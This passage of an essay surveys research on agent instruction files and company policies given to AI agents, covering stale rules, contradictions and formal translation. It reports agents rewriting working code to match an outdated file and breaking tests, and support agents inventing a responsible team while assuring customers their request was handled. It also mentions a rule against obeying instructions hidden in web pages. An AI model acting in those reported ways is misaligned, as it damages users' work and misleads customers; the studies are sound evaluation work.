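Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The average file more than tripled in length over its life. Developers seldom removed instructions one at a time. Two thirds of the removed instructions were deleted in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of the file, which then grew again, faster than before. XCON had gone through the same cycle of growth and rewriting in 1980.

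Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why an instruction is there. Adding one is easy, but deleting it may bring back the problem it solved. Testing each instruction separately is not enough, because two may prevent the same mistake, and the mistake returns only when both are removed. To be certain, a developer would have to test every subset, and the median file's 39 instructions have 2³⁹ subsets, or about 550 billion.

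The same idea gives a formula for the chance h(a) that someone deletes an instruction when the file has changed a times since they added it:

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a),

where e^(−ba) is the chance that anyone still knows the reason and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Because the first factor shrinks by a constant proportion with every change, the chances of deletion add up to a finite total, and some instructions survive indefinitely. The best fit was b = 0.222. On that figure, half the reasons are gone after ln 2 / 0.222 ≈ 3.1 changes, and nobody ever individually deletes about three quarters of the instructions.

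This is an inference from the pattern of deletions, because nobody asked the developers what they remembered. A model in which old instructions survive simply because they are the good ones fitted the data worse. Developers also deleted their own instructions a third more often than other people's, as one would expect if they knew why they had written them.

William Clancey had the same trouble with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which did not state its reason. English makes it easy to add a reason, yet only 0.9% of the instructions included one. Chakrabarti tested adding reasons on artificial tasks in which a model had to discover hidden requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times. After 51 rounds, files without comments were 211% longer than necessary, and files with comments giving the reasons were 1.4% longer. Both kinds met only 44% of the requirements. In a separate test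 of 15 rounds, comments copied from unrelated tasks kept the files about as short as genuine comments did, so the reasons may not explain the whole effect.

### Files that do not match the code

Unlike most manuals, a software project's can be compared with a record of actual practice, its code. Ghimire and Damian (2026) made this comparison for 3,346 projects in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checking 41,090 statements about where files are and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others.

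Only about 2.2% of the statements about location were wrong. When moving a file made a statement false, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, usually in the same change that moved the file. Most documentation is maintained much less well than this, which counts in favour of writing knowledge in English.

The rules were less accurate. The code already violated 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and it kept violating nearly all of those 33. One file banned a library from business code that imported it in 107 places. These developers were often describing the program they wanted. Like Johnson's teacher at the medical school, they wrote down a method that the work did not follow, although in some cases they knew this and planned to change the work.

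An agent that reads such a file has to choose between the text and the code when they conflict. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

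Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and neither rewrote existing code. This fix was quicker than most corrections to a formal knowledge base.

But the sentence is right only if the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. In many of the projects Ghimire and Damian studied, the rule was newer than the code. An agent with this sentence in its instructions might well keep using the library the team is trying to remove. The better remedy, though it takes more work, is to mark each such rule as a goal and list the places that do not yet comply.

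Instructions in different files can also conflict. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 1,000 projects and found that many keep separate files for different agents. They judged that 16.1% of 386 pairs of matching sections gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file tells agents to check the format of JavaScript code with Prettier, while another requires a rival program, Biome. Some of these differences may be deliberate. About 40% of the files had only one recorded change, which suggests that many developers had done little to keep them current.

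*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists contradictions within a single file among six typical faults. It quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that "if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily". A rule engine may also pick arbitrarily, as the Hubble team found, but an engineer can look up how it chooses.

### Company policies

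Companies also give written policies to agents that deal with customers. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a common test of such agents. The agent receives a policy for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and must carry out permitted requests and refuse the others. Some rules are precise. For example, the airline policy reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking.

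Other rules have more than one reasonable reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents disagree about whether a customer with an unchangeable flight may change it after upgrading the cabin. A human employee could ask a supervisor, whose answer would become the office's practice, but the agent has only the text. People disagree too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed only 65 to 74% of the time about whether an agent had complied with its policy, and none of the automatic judges did better than always answering "compliant".

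These policies are probably easier than most. *DRIP-R* (2026) points out that the policies in such tests are usually short, artificial and cleanly written. Its own test uses a real retailer's policy, which is spread over several documents and scores 11.9 for reading difficulty, compared with 7.9 to 9.6 for the policies in earlier tests.

Gaps in a policy may be worse than ambiguities. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), seven AI systems each built a customer-support agent from a company's documents. Adding dated drafts or dozens of irrelevant documents did no harm, at least in a small collection. Deleting the clauses that decided a case lowered the success rate by a median of 15 percentage points. One of these clauses named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the team blank or passed the request to a person. Agents built by six of the seven systems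 failed every audit-log request, sending it to a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable and assuring the customer that it was on its way.

The ability to fill gaps, which Yang and colleagues expected to fix brittleness, can also produce a new form of it. An agent can use general knowledge about marsh plants to save a papyrus, because that knowledge is true everywhere. But which team handles audit logs is a fact about one company, so an agent that fills this gap is guessing. The closed-world assumption was a crude way to handle missing facts, but it at least worked the same way every time, so an engineer could predict the result.

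### Codes of conduct for models

AI developers also write rules in English for their own models, such as OpenAI's code of conduct, the Model Spec. Xu and Wu note that under the Model Spec, text returned by a tool has no authority of its own, which is meant to stop an instruction hidden in a web page from taking control of an agent. They think that ranking instructions above tool output in this way explains why agents followed stale files, since an agent receives the file as an instruction but reads the code through a tool. They did not examine the models' internals, and one of their two agents ran on a model from Anthropic, which has its own rules. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it illustrates how a sensible rule can cause harm in a case its writers did not have in mind.

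A ranking settles conflicts between sources of different rank, but not between two rules from the same source. *Arbiter* (2026) analyzes the instructions that Anthropic places before every Claude Code session. The researchers divided them into 56 blocks, used a language model to compare pairs of blocks, and found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. One block told the agent to "ALWAYS" use its to-do list, while the instructions for saving a change to the project's history told it to "NEVER" do so. Another 13 problems were rules repeated in two or three places with slight differences.

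A sensible reader would probably treat the "never" as an exception to the "always", so a contradiction in the text does not show how often an agent goes wrong. The repetitions may matter more for upkeep, because anyone who changes a rule in one place has to know where else it appears. The analysis does show that software can flag contradictions in English text, though it relies on a model's judgement and can miss some.

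### AI that writes the formal notation

Clark and colleagues preferred English in 2020 largely because translating knowledge into logic was slow and unreliable. Language models can now do much of that translation. In mathematics, they have helped produce formally verified results, including the progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues mention.

If formal notation becomes easy enough to write, the main economic reason for leaving knowledge in English disappears. But mathematics is an easier case than law because its concepts are already exact and a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. An agent can therefore try thousands of times and use the checker to tell when it has succeeded. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues compared translating a statute to choosing the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove a theorem from its axioms, but they cannot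 prove in the same way that the axioms are the right ones. A proof checker would accept both the first and the last definition of "parent" in the nationality program.

Software rules are an intermediate case, since folders and libraries are fairly exact concepts. Ghimire and Damian had a language model read 1,645 sentences that might contain rules and turn the usable ones into a form that a program could check. A person reviewed every one. About half of the sentences that stated a rule could not be checked, for example because they named parts of the program that matched no particular folder. Of the 51 rules that the checker reported as broken from the start, 18 were false alarms, mostly because the check did not match what the rule's writer had meant. Some writers, for instance, had listed exceptions in another file.

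Models have similar trouble with official rules. When Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate whole rulebooks into logic, the translation worked very well for baggage rules but badly for tax rules. A company can get a new translation within minutes, but it still needs someone who understands tax to check whether the translation is good.

Even an imperfect translation into formal rules can expose gaps in the original text. Sergot and colleagues found the missing provision about abandoned babies, and Nair and colleagues found that an airline had not specified which bag travels free. When the nationality team demonstrated its program in January 1984, officials who had helped draft the Act suggested that such programs might help with drafting.

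This suggests keeping English as the master copy and having a model produce a new formal version after each amendment, mainly to check for contradictions and run test cases. People who write only English could then use the tools that Bench-Capon and Coenen wanted. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* similarly proposes turning the clauses of company policies into tests that a program can apply, and setting apart those that need interpretation. It calls building and validating such tests the main open problem. Because translation would take little effort, several models could also translate the same clause, and a person could review only the clauses on which they differ, though this would miss any misreading that the models share.

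Medicine would gain less from this than law. A statute is the final authority on its subject, so a program that captures it exactly gives the right answer by definition. A treatment guideline describes patients and drugs, and it can be wrong or incomplete even when the translation is accurate. A formal copy of a chemotherapy plan might show that two of its doses conflict, but it would still lack anything the original left out, such as how to adjust treatment around a wedding.
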